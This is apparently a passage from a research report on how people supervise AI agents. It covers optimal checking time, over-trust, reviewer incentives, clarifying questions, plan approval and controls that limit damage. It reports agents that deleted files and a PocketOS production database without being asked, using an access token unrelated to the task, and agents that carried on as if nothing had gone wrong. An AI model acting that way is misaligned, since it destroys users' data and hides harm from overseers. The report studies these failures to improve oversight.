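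In the programming experiment, participants who often used agents were no better or worse at fixing hidden defects than those who rarely did. This is limited evidence on whether skill declines with use, because with 36 people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss, and it tested each person only once. The result also gives no sign that people learn to check agents simply by using them.

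Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and task rotation to protect attention, and regular work without AI to preserve skill. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers still catch them. Repeating this test over several months would provide the measurement that Mitchell and colleagues' argument lacks.

### Does knowing the subject help?

People who know the subject of a task get better results from agents, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). The study used an AI model to analyse about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner. An accountant who had never written Python, but could say exactly which rules a program for reconciling accounts must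 follow, counted as an expert.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that succeeded, with evidence such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Sessions that ran into trouble but still succeeded, with such evidence | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed without producing any code | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide much of the benefit. A user's profession mattered less. People in software-related jobs succeeded in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

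Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which makes it less likely that experts simply chose easier tasks. But AI models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that goes well may make its user look knowledgeable. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude, so the rating partly measures oversight itself. The study also can't show how many errors people miss, because a session would still count as a success if neither the user nor the tests caught a mistake.

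In the programming experiment, self-described beginners in Python fixed 2 of 12 hidden defects, intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern agrees with Anthropic's. Someone who knows the contracts and billing rules would probably check the customer reports better than someone who only knows the agent well. Even so, the advanced programmers missed six of their 14 defects, and peer reviewers whom a journal had considered qualified to judge the work overlooked most of the planted errors.

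## How much checking is worth its cost?

A supervisor who keeps checking will find more errors, but tends to find fewer with each extra minute. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out when to stop, based on how often the agent is wrong, how long its errors take to find, and how much harm they do if missed. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors, but then cut his throat and spent two minutes bandaging it.

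### When to stop looking

The model borrows from the theory of search that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If someone looks steadily for a thing without knowing where it is, the chance that they still haven't found it shrinks by the same fraction every minute. If an error takes *k* minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is

1 − e^(−*t*/*k*).

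In Lijo's example, *k* is 5 minutes. Five minutes of checking then finds 63% of errors, ten minutes 86%, and fifteen minutes 95%.

Repairing an error takes 10 minutes in the example, and an escaped error costs 600 minutes to sort out later, so finding one saves 590 minutes. Suppose that after a check of some length there is still a 2% chance that the draft contains an error the check missed. One more minute has about a one-in-five chance of exposing such an error, so it saves an average of 0.02 × 0.2 × 590 ≈ 2.4 minutes and is worth spending. The saving falls to one minute when the chance of a remaining error is

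*k* ÷ (cost of an escaped error − cost of a repair) = 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%.

Looking any longer costs more than it saves. If the agent's drafts are wrong less than 0.85% of the time to begin with, even the first minute doesn't pay. If they are wrong more often, the best checking time is

*k* × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%).

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
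|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5.0 |

Lijo's main conclusion is that a more accurate agent speeds up the work but doesn't change the number of errors that escape, until checking is no longer worthwhile and the supervisor stops. As the agent improves, the supervisor has less reason to check and so misses a larger share of the errors that remain.

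Making the work easier to check reduces both checking time and escaped errors. Suppose the agent linked every charge in a customer report to the invoice and contract clause behind it, and this halved the average search time to 2.5 minutes. With 5% of drafts wrong, the best checking time would fall from 8.9 to 6.2 minutes, and escaped errors would fall from 8.5 to 4.2 per 1,000 drafts. Halving the agent's error rate instead would cut the best checking time to 5.4 minutes but leave escaped errors at 8.5.

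Cases close to the threshold are an exception. If 1% of drafts are wrong, easier checking raises the best checking time from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because a search that was barely worth starting is now more worthwhile. The total cost, including the cost of escaped errors, still falls.

A low detection rate for rare errors is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. In the table, a supervisor with perfect judgement finds only 15% of the errors when 1% of drafts are wrong. This hardly justifies approving a dangerous command, though, since reading a command takes seconds and the damage can far exceed ten hours of work.

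### Too much trust and too little

The supervisor in this model knows how often the agent is wrong, but real supervisors have to guess. Suppose 9% of drafts contain an error. We can then compare a supervisor who knows this with one who believes the rate is 0.9% and one who believes it is 90%.

| Believed error rate | Checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Average total cost per draft |
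|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.3 minutes | 85 | 51.2 minutes |
| 9% (correct) | 11.8 minutes | 8.5 | 17.7 minutes |
| 90% | 23.3 minutes | 0.8 | 24.7 minutes |

The total includes checking, repairs and the later cost of escaped errors. Trusting the agent too much costs 33.5 minutes a draft, and trusting it too little costs 7. The reason is that a tenfold mistake changes the checking time by the same 11.5 minutes in either direction, but it multiplies escaped errors by ten in one direction and divides an already small number by ten in the other. For a supervisor who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, Lijo's general formula for the loss is

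*k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

The over-trusting supervisor finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner than the well-informed one, and so looks better if only that time is counted. But the errors this supervisor misses create work later, often for someone else.

The difference between the time lost to over-trust and to distrust shrinks when the agent makes fewer errors, because there are fewer to miss. If only 3% of drafts were wrong, a supervisor who believed the rate was 0.3% would check nothing and lose 6.4 minutes a draft, slightly less than the 7 minutes lost through tenfold distrust. Over-trust therefore wastes the most time with agents that are wrong fairly often but look reliable.

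### Where the model breaks down

In the model, a draft contains at most one important error, repairs always work, and the supervisor never mistakes good work for bad. The supervisor also chooses a checking time in advance and sticks to it. If the supervisor instead stops at the first error, a more accurate agent leaves slightly more errors in the finished work. When 2% of drafts are wrong, 8.4 errors remain per 1,000 drafts, compared with 6.0 when 30% are wrong.

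Other detection curves change the results more. Lijo tried one in which searching becomes less productive over time and one in which it becomes more productive. With both, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors changes as the agent improves. Lijo proves that the result about over-trust holds for any detection curve: a supervisor who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer, and never lets fewer errors through, than one who estimates it correctly.

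A supervisor who shares a mistake, such as the outdated interest rate, won't catch it however long they check, but the exponential curve also implies that enough checking would catch every error. If half of an agent's errors are shared in this way, halving its error rate would halve them while longer checks would not, so accuracy would matter more than the model suggests.

The supervisor may also run out of time before reaching the best stopping point. We have assumed that a 15-minute check finds 60% of the errors in a customer report, which implies an average search time of 16.4 minutes. With Lijo's costs for repairs and escaped errors, the threshold rises to 2.8%, and the best check of a report from an agent with a 5% error rate takes 9.6 minutes. Sixty such checks would take nearly 580 minutes, but the supervisor has only 360. While time is short, a more accurate agent does make the work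 cleaner, because the supervisor still checks for the full 360 minutes and there are fewer errors to miss. When the error rate falls to about 4%, the best check takes six minutes and all 60 fit into the day.

If the curve is right, the supervisor should also spread those 360 minutes evenly. Spending six minutes on each of the 60 reports would catch 0.92 errors a day, compared with 0.72 from checking 24 reports for 15 minutes each, because the supervisor finds errors fastest in the first minutes of a check. But if it takes five minutes to open the right contract and invoices, the supervisor will find very little in that time, and fewer, longer checks may be better.

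### An AI reviewer with a false belief

Lijo has not tested the model on people. The paper's one experiment used an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly accounts. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, so a full check saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

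When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it made more lookups as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it checked either every line or none, rather than adding lookups gradually. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews when the stated rate was 2%, and every line in all reviews when the rate was 10% or more.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of which were wrong, and told it that the error rate was 3%, when it was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the 12 errors. When given the true rate, it caught all 12. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

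The false belief made the reviewer check less, but it still corrected every error exposed by the lines it looked up. A warning to treat claims about the error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

These results support the prediction about over-trust, at least for one AI model doing one kind of task with the costs written into its instructions. They don't test the claim that greater accuracy leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged, because a full check of nine lookups found every planted error, whereas in the theoretical model a search can always miss something.

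The experiment also included a case where checking was a waste. The AI model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In a comparison on 20 sets of accounts, the reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing, and the two models together cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as a stronger model working alone. A supervisor could have skipped the review, but would first have needed enough checks that found no errors to know that errors were rare.

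### Consultants who finished sooner

Studies of people using AI assistance usually report time and quality separately. To combine them, Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the additional errors per task. The result is the *break-even cost*, measured in minutes per error. The assistance saves time overall only if correcting an escaped error takes less time than this.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) asked 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The consultants had a spreadsheet that looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. They used the April 2023 version, so the results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but they are still useful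 evidence of how people behave when a capable system fails.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Consultants who had the introduction saved 11.5 minutes and gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 than those without AI. Their break-even cost is

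11.5 ÷ 0.245 ≈ 47 minutes.

For the group without the introduction, the figure is 49 minutes. A company that acts on the wrong brand recommendation will probably lose more than that.

The model predicts that people who trust a system too much will work faster and be wrong more often. It predicts the same for well-informed people who have little to lose, since low stakes make checking less worthwhile. The consultants' performance could affect their bonuses, but no client depended on the answer. Lijo notes that the published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

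Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as clearer and more persuasive, even among the wrong ones. A manager who checked the recommendations by judging their reasoning could therefore have been misled. On a different set of tasks, chosen to suit GPT-4, consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The consultants knew this kind of work well, but they could not reliably tell when a task was beyond the system's abilities.

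### How review limits the time saved

A supervisor who reviews everything gives up much of an agent's speed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, measured this on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt at it. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast as the expert, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's 39% of the time.

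Suppose an expert reviews each draft and redoes the task whenever the draft is not the better of the two. The average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without AI. Asking for new drafts until one is good enough raises this to 1.39. With GPT-4o, an older model whose drafts won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have finished sooner by ignoring the model.

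OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that such figures leave out the work of specifying the task and verifying the result. Lijo adds that better drafts can't close the gap. Even if every GPT-5 draft were perfect, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to 404 ÷ 113.5 ≈ 3.6 times. The 2025 win rates are out of date, and experts will have to redo fewer tasks with newer models, but even an instant, flawless model would give a speedup of only 3.7 times if experts still spent 109 minutes on each review.

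The 1.12 figure is probably too low even for 2025. An expert would not redo every losing draft, since graders most often called GPT-5's losing drafts acceptable but weaker. But the calculation also assumes that review catches every bad draft, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Graders put roughly 3% of the losing drafts in that category.

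### When developers misjudge the time they save

Supervisors may not know whether AI is saving them time. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 of their own tasks. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), and they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

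Lijo reanalysed the data to see how often AI had helped. Each developer did each task only once, with AI or without it, so AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The closest thing to a count of escaped errors is the time developers spent fixing their work after someone else had reviewed it. This averaged 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

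The slowdown measured in the first trial also appears to be out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Some also said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which a comparison of times alone would miss.

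METR has since turned to less direct methods:

- METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long seven staff members' work with Claude Code would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher regards as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity.
- In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that people thought AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These are medians, and METR warns that self-reports may be too high.
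- In July, METR (2026) estimated how much AI helps researchers at Anthropic from an eightfold rise in the amount of code they produced.

AI has very probably sped up software development since the first trial. But none of these three methods counts the errors that people missed, so some of the time saved could come from people checking less.

### Paying people to stay alert

Lijo's supervisor counts all the time lost to an escaped error, no matter who loses it. Suppose a real supervisor would lose only a tenth of that time, or 60 minutes. The threshold for checking rises from 0.85% to 5 ÷ 50 = 10%, so a supervisor who considers only their own time won't check an agent that is wrong 5% of the time.

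An employer can try to correct this by paying for accurate work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that doing so becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises their argument in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose a proper check finds 60% of errors, and a supervisor needs at least $5 to make the effort worthwhile. The employer pays a bonus for every report that turns out to be correct. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct report from 95% to 98%, so the bonus must be at least

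$5 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $167 per report.

The employer pays the bonus for nearly every report, including the many that were right before anyone checked them. If the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct report by only 0.3 percentage points, and the bonus rises to about $1,667. The check is also worth less because there are fewer errors to catch. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an employer may reasonably delay using better AI, accept occasional failures without oversight, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

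In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1 ÷ the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The proof assumes that the employer can't fine people for mistakes.

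Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of the work and paying the supervisor a bonus for each one corrected. If the employer plants errors in 5% of reports and pays $167 for each correction, a supervisor who corrects 60% of them earns an average of about $5 a report, however rarely the agent makes mistakes. The supervisor must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and someone has to remove the planted errors the supervisor misses before the reports go out. The scheme is pointless if the agent's errors are so rare and cost so little that checking isn't worth paying for.

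All of this assumes that supervisors work only as hard as their pay rewards. Many also care about their reputation or their customers, which would lower the bonus they need. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found experimentally that changing people's incentives to use their own judgement improved the joint performance of people and AI. It also increased their mental effort, and they completed fewer tasks.

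## Can errors be stopped before the work begins?

A supervisor who corrects an instruction before the agent starts prevents all the wrong work that would have followed from it. If the instruction contains last year's interest rate, replacing it takes a minute before the work begins, but a day later it means redoing 60 reports. Four designs are meant to reveal such errors early. The agent can ask questions, state its assumptions, submit a plan for approval, or work to *acceptance tests*, which are conditions written in advance that the result must meet.

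| Design | Instruction errors it can expose | Instruction errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Gaps and vague wording that the agent notices | Gaps the agent fills without noticing; false beliefs it has no reason to doubt |
| Stated assumptions | Choices the agent knows it is making | Choices it makes unawares; assumptions the supervisor shares or never reads |
| Plan approval | A misread aim; a missing or impossible step | Details too small to appear in the plan; false beliefs the supervisor still holds |
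| Acceptance tests | Gaps and contradictions that come to light while someone writes the tests | Rules nobody thought of; false beliefs built into the tests |

A supervisor who believes the old interest rate is correct will give it as the answer to a question, accept it as an assumption, approve a plan that contains it, and write it into the tests, so the error can go undetected in all four checks. Only a source outside the conversation can reveal the mistake. If the agent reads a signed contract before it starts and reports that the rate there is different, the supervisor has a reason to look again. A plan that includes looking up the rate, or a test that compares each charge with the contract, would also give the supervisor a reason to do so.

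### What agents gain by asking

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, measured how unclear instructions affect agents' performance. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote six weaker versions of each, with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. One task originally asked for a file's exact line count. One weaker version asked for a suitable summary instead, and another named the file without saying what to produce. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's tool calls), for 20,160 runs in total.

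| Weakness in the instruction | Task completed | Completed within the rules | Completed within the rules if someone had answered the agents' questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
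| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked a question, the researchers substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete instruction. This assumes that one answer would have supplied all the missing information.

Unclear goals reduced completion the most. With answers, the agents would have completed about 35% of these tasks instead of 20%, still far below 77%. The main obstacle is that they seldom asked. Agents asked a question in 9 to 11% of the runs with weakened instructions in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth. The results for goals also somewhat understate the agents' performance, because runs where the agent sensibly stopped to ask counted as unfinished.

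When constraints were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as before, but every finished run broke the missing rule. This is unsurprising, because nobody had told them the rule and the researchers had given them tools that led to forbidden material. Answering the agents' questions would have raised the share of runs that respected the constraints by less than five percentage points. An agent that sees a clear way to finish probably has little reason to ask whether something is off limits, so the supervisor has to state the constraints.

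In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two details from the instructions for 100 tasks that required various software tools. They then tested whether agents did better when they could ask a simulated user, an AI model that knew the missing details. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on every task with complete instructions. With details missing, it succeeded in 47% of cases when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. GPT-5.2's success rate with details missing rose from 42% to 74% when it could ask.

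These gains may not carry over to office work. On finance, human resources and other tasks in a simulated company, asking added only 4 to 7 points, although the models often failed those tasks even with complete instructions. On coding tasks, the gain depended on the model. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. All these models date from 2025.

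A vague phrase can be harder for agents to handle than missing information. Pu and colleagues observed that agents told to use "the file" often confidently picked a file, whereas deleting the information entirely sometimes made them realise that something was missing. The estimates from AM-Bench fit this. Missing goals did more harm than ambiguous ones when nobody answered the agents' questions, but less harm once those questions were taken into account.

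### Which questions help?

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports. One AI system then questioned a simulated user, and another tried to fix the bug. Success depended most on information about the error itself, such as the crash message, and next on guidance about how to fix it. A description of what the program should have done seemed to matter less, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle the order.

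The user also has to be able to answer the question. Users could supply what they saw or could copy, such as an error message or a version number, but they could rarely explain a program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer, though a real user might know more or less than the report included. In office work, a supervisor can probably forward a contract more easily than explain how the billing system rounds interest.

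Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that matter and that users can answer. Without any questions, the repair agent fixed 22.4% of 250 faults, compared with 41.6% when it had the complete reports. GPT-5 raised the rate to 35.6% by asking 5.1 questions per fault. The small model raised it to 36.8% with 3.0 questions per fault, closing about three-quarters of the gap. When the researchers trained the small model without regard to whether users could answer, the rate fell to 24.4%, two percentage points above the rate with no questions.

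### When is a question worth the interruption?

Pu and colleagues list three costs of asking: it interrupts the person, it leaves the agent waiting, and too many questions erode the person's confidence in the agent. A question is worth asking if

chance that the answer changes the work × cost of the wrong work > cost of the question.

Suppose a question takes five minutes of the supervisor's time and has a 5% chance of changing the work, and correcting a customer report takes ten minutes. A question about the interest rate affects all 60 reports, so it saves an average of 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes of corrections. A question about one customer's invoice saves only half a minute, so the agent should not ask it unless a missed error would take far more than ten minutes to fix. An agent that can ask only a few questions should therefore ask about details that recur across the work.

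Agents can adjust how many questions they ask. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting in the session to help, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The additional 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 it asked the executive.

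An AI model that always asks for clarification before answering can do worse than one that never asks. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tested a small model on questions about financial tables, about 16% of which were ambiguous. The model scored 0.31 out of 1 when it always answered at once and 0.18 when it had to ask for clarification first. When it could choose, it asked for clarification on about 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

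Li and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for questions whose answers made the correct result more likely, and a penalty for asking when the request was already clear. Its score rose to 0.80, and it asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Because clear requests were much more common, roughly three in five of its questions were still needless. A supervisor who receives mostly needless questions may start answering them without much thought, as people do with approval prompts.

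*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to ask only when asking improves the result. In the paper's example, an agent has to choose between two flights that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive could affect the choice, but asking about their favourite airline would only reveal something about the user, because both flights are on the same airline.

During training, the system returns to the same point in a conversation many times. In some runs it asks a particular question and then carries on, and in others it carries on without asking it. The value of the question is

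average score after asking − average score without asking.

If the agent books a suitable flight in nine out of ten runs after asking about the arrival time, and in five out of ten without asking, the question is worth 0.4, while the airline question is worth nothing. A small predictor learns to estimate these values from the conversation so far, and the finished system asks the question with the highest estimate if that estimate is above zero. The researchers repeat the comparison throughout training because an agent that improves may make better use of an answer or may learn to do without it.

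With this training, a small model succeeded in 64% of travel-planning tasks, compared with 50% for the best alternative method. Most of the other gains were smaller. On requests that rested on a false premise, accuracy rose from 57% to 61%, and the agent cleared up every false premise in only about half of the tasks. The users were simulated, and questions carried no penalty unless the test deducted points for them. In real use, the threshold would have to be above zero because answering takes a supervisor's time.

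### Stating assumptions

An agent that states an assumption can carry on without waiting for a reply, but it first has to notice that it is assuming something. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents that search the web and write long research reports. They began with 203 cases in which one of three junior researchers had reworded a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first. The first question lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

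Wen and colleagues then weakened the questions in three existing tests in the same ways, for example by changing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers". The resulting reports met fewer of the original question's requirements, especially when scope or terminology was missing, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A reviewer could therefore check such a report against its sources, find every claim supported, and not realise that it answered a different question.

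All three agents usually wrote the report without showing that they had noticed the gap. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the gap.

That does not make stating assumptions harmful. Agents probably notice the largest gaps most easily, and those are the hardest to fill by guessing. Stating an assumption is also useful mainly because a reader can correct it, but the researchers graded each report as it stood. Less work has to be redone if the correction comes early. An agent that sends its assumptions as it starts risks only the work it does before the supervisor objects, whereas assumptions on the first page of a finished report arrive after all the work is done.

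### Approving a plan

A plan can reveal a misunderstanding that neither side has noticed. The developer who asked for pagination and got an endlessly scrolling page could have caught the mistake in a one-line plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, but that rate doesn't measure how well they recognised the bad ones.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in planning helps people judge when to trust an agent. The 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. About half could edit the assistant's plans, and the others had to accept them. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

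Editing a plan did not make people better at judging whether to trust it. With or without editing, they were right only about half the time. In one task, the assistant had to make two currency trades. It could carry out only one action per step, but its plan put both trades into a single step. The unedited plan never worked, but 80 to 89% of the people who had to accept it trusted it. Only 10 to 13% of those who could edit it ended up with the right result.

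People's edits also made the plan worse, on average, on the three tasks where it was already good. On one of these, setting an alarm, the success rate fell from about nine in ten to just under eight in ten.

The assistant used GPT-3.5, a very old model now, and the participants were working on somebody else's errands for small bonuses. The measure of judgement is also strict, because it counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, even though the assistant reached the right result from one of those plans 78% of the time when it worked alone. The task descriptions were sound, so the experiment shows how people respond to the assistant's planning errors, not their own. A supervisor planning their own work would probably notice more often when the assistant had misunderstood their aim, but they would be no more likely to notice a step based on their own false belief.

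A plan may still help by leading the agent to ask questions. Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting an agent on the simulated company's tasks, and the agent asked the most questions when it had to make an explicit plan.

### Acceptance tests and longer instructions

To write an acceptance test, the supervisor has to decide in advance what a correct result looks like. For the customer reports, a test might require every interest charge to match the rate in the customer's contract. It might also include a correct sample report for a customer who pays in a foreign currency.

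Worked examples may have helped agents recover a missing rule in the experiments with damaged task descriptions, and an acceptance test can serve as such an example. But people test only for problems they have thought of, like the programmers whose code passed their own tests and failed hidden ones. An agent that has misread the instruction won't fill that gap by writing the tests. A test for a market report can require a source and date for every figure, but it can't establish that the recommendation is sound.

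Many people try to prevent errors by writing longer instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals experienced with AI tools to describe a months-long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The descriptions for a colleague averaged 175 words and mostly explained the goal and why it mattered. Those for an AI system averaged 346 words and specified how to do the work, with output templates, lists of approved sources, and points at which to stop and report. One participant told the AI system to wait for approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review.

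The participants thought that an AI system would take their instructions literally and miss their purpose. One worried that, if told only to "use a database", it would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would have picked something simpler. The study shows which errors people try to prevent, but nobody carried out the projects, so it doesn't show whether the longer instructions prevent them. Extra detail also creates more opportunities for contradictions, and writers can't include what they don't know. Several participants wanted the AI system to question their requests before starting, partly because people often aren't clear about what they want at the start of a project.

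Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent could first produce a rough draft of the result or do a *test run*, a miniature version of the whole task. They have not tested either idea, but a test run suits the customer reports well. The agent would write one report, and a colleague would compare it with the signed contract before the agent wrote the other 59. The comparison would expose the old interest rate and any faulty calculation that the agent would otherwise repeat in every report. It would not expose a mistake that affects only the three customers who pay in a foreign currency, unless the trial report was for one of them.

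## Which controls limit the harm from an error nobody noticed?

If the colleague who compares the trial report with the contract overlooks the old interest rate, the agent will repeat it in the other 59 reports. The harm depends on how many reports are wrong, how widely they circulate (their *reach*), and how hard their effects are to reverse (their *permanence*). A company can limit all three without knowing that there is an error.

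| Control | What it mainly limits | Example for the customer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Reach | The agent can read invoices but can't email customers |
| Fixed prohibitions | Reach; also permanence if they protect backups | Software stops the agent from deleting any invoice |
| Staging | Reach | Reports wait in a folder until someone releases them |
| Undo | Permanence | The company can restore yesterday's customer records |
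| Limits on size and speed | Number of wrong items | The agent has to stop after 20 reports |
| Release in small steps | Reach | Thirty customers get their reports a few days before the rest |

### How permanent is the damage?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, which give some idea of what happens without these controls. In 207 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm or someone had demonstrated an attack. Among the cases where the researchers could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved permanent data loss (23% total, 17% partial). Another 29% took considerable effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. People rarely post publicly about files they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

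In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The harm spread beyond the project folder in 42% of cases, for example to personal files or system settings.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development. A television case reported in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026) suggests that other fields face the same risk when an agent can access the only finished copy of something.

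### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

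To do so, it looked for an access token (a digital key) and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The hosting company, Railway, carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

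Railway later recovered all the data. Its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so the delay would have been more than long enough. It would help less with an error that nobody notices for months, such as a wrong interest rate.

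Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Each has a reason to blame the other. In either case, Crane was using a token that could do far more than its purpose required.

### Permissions and prohibitions

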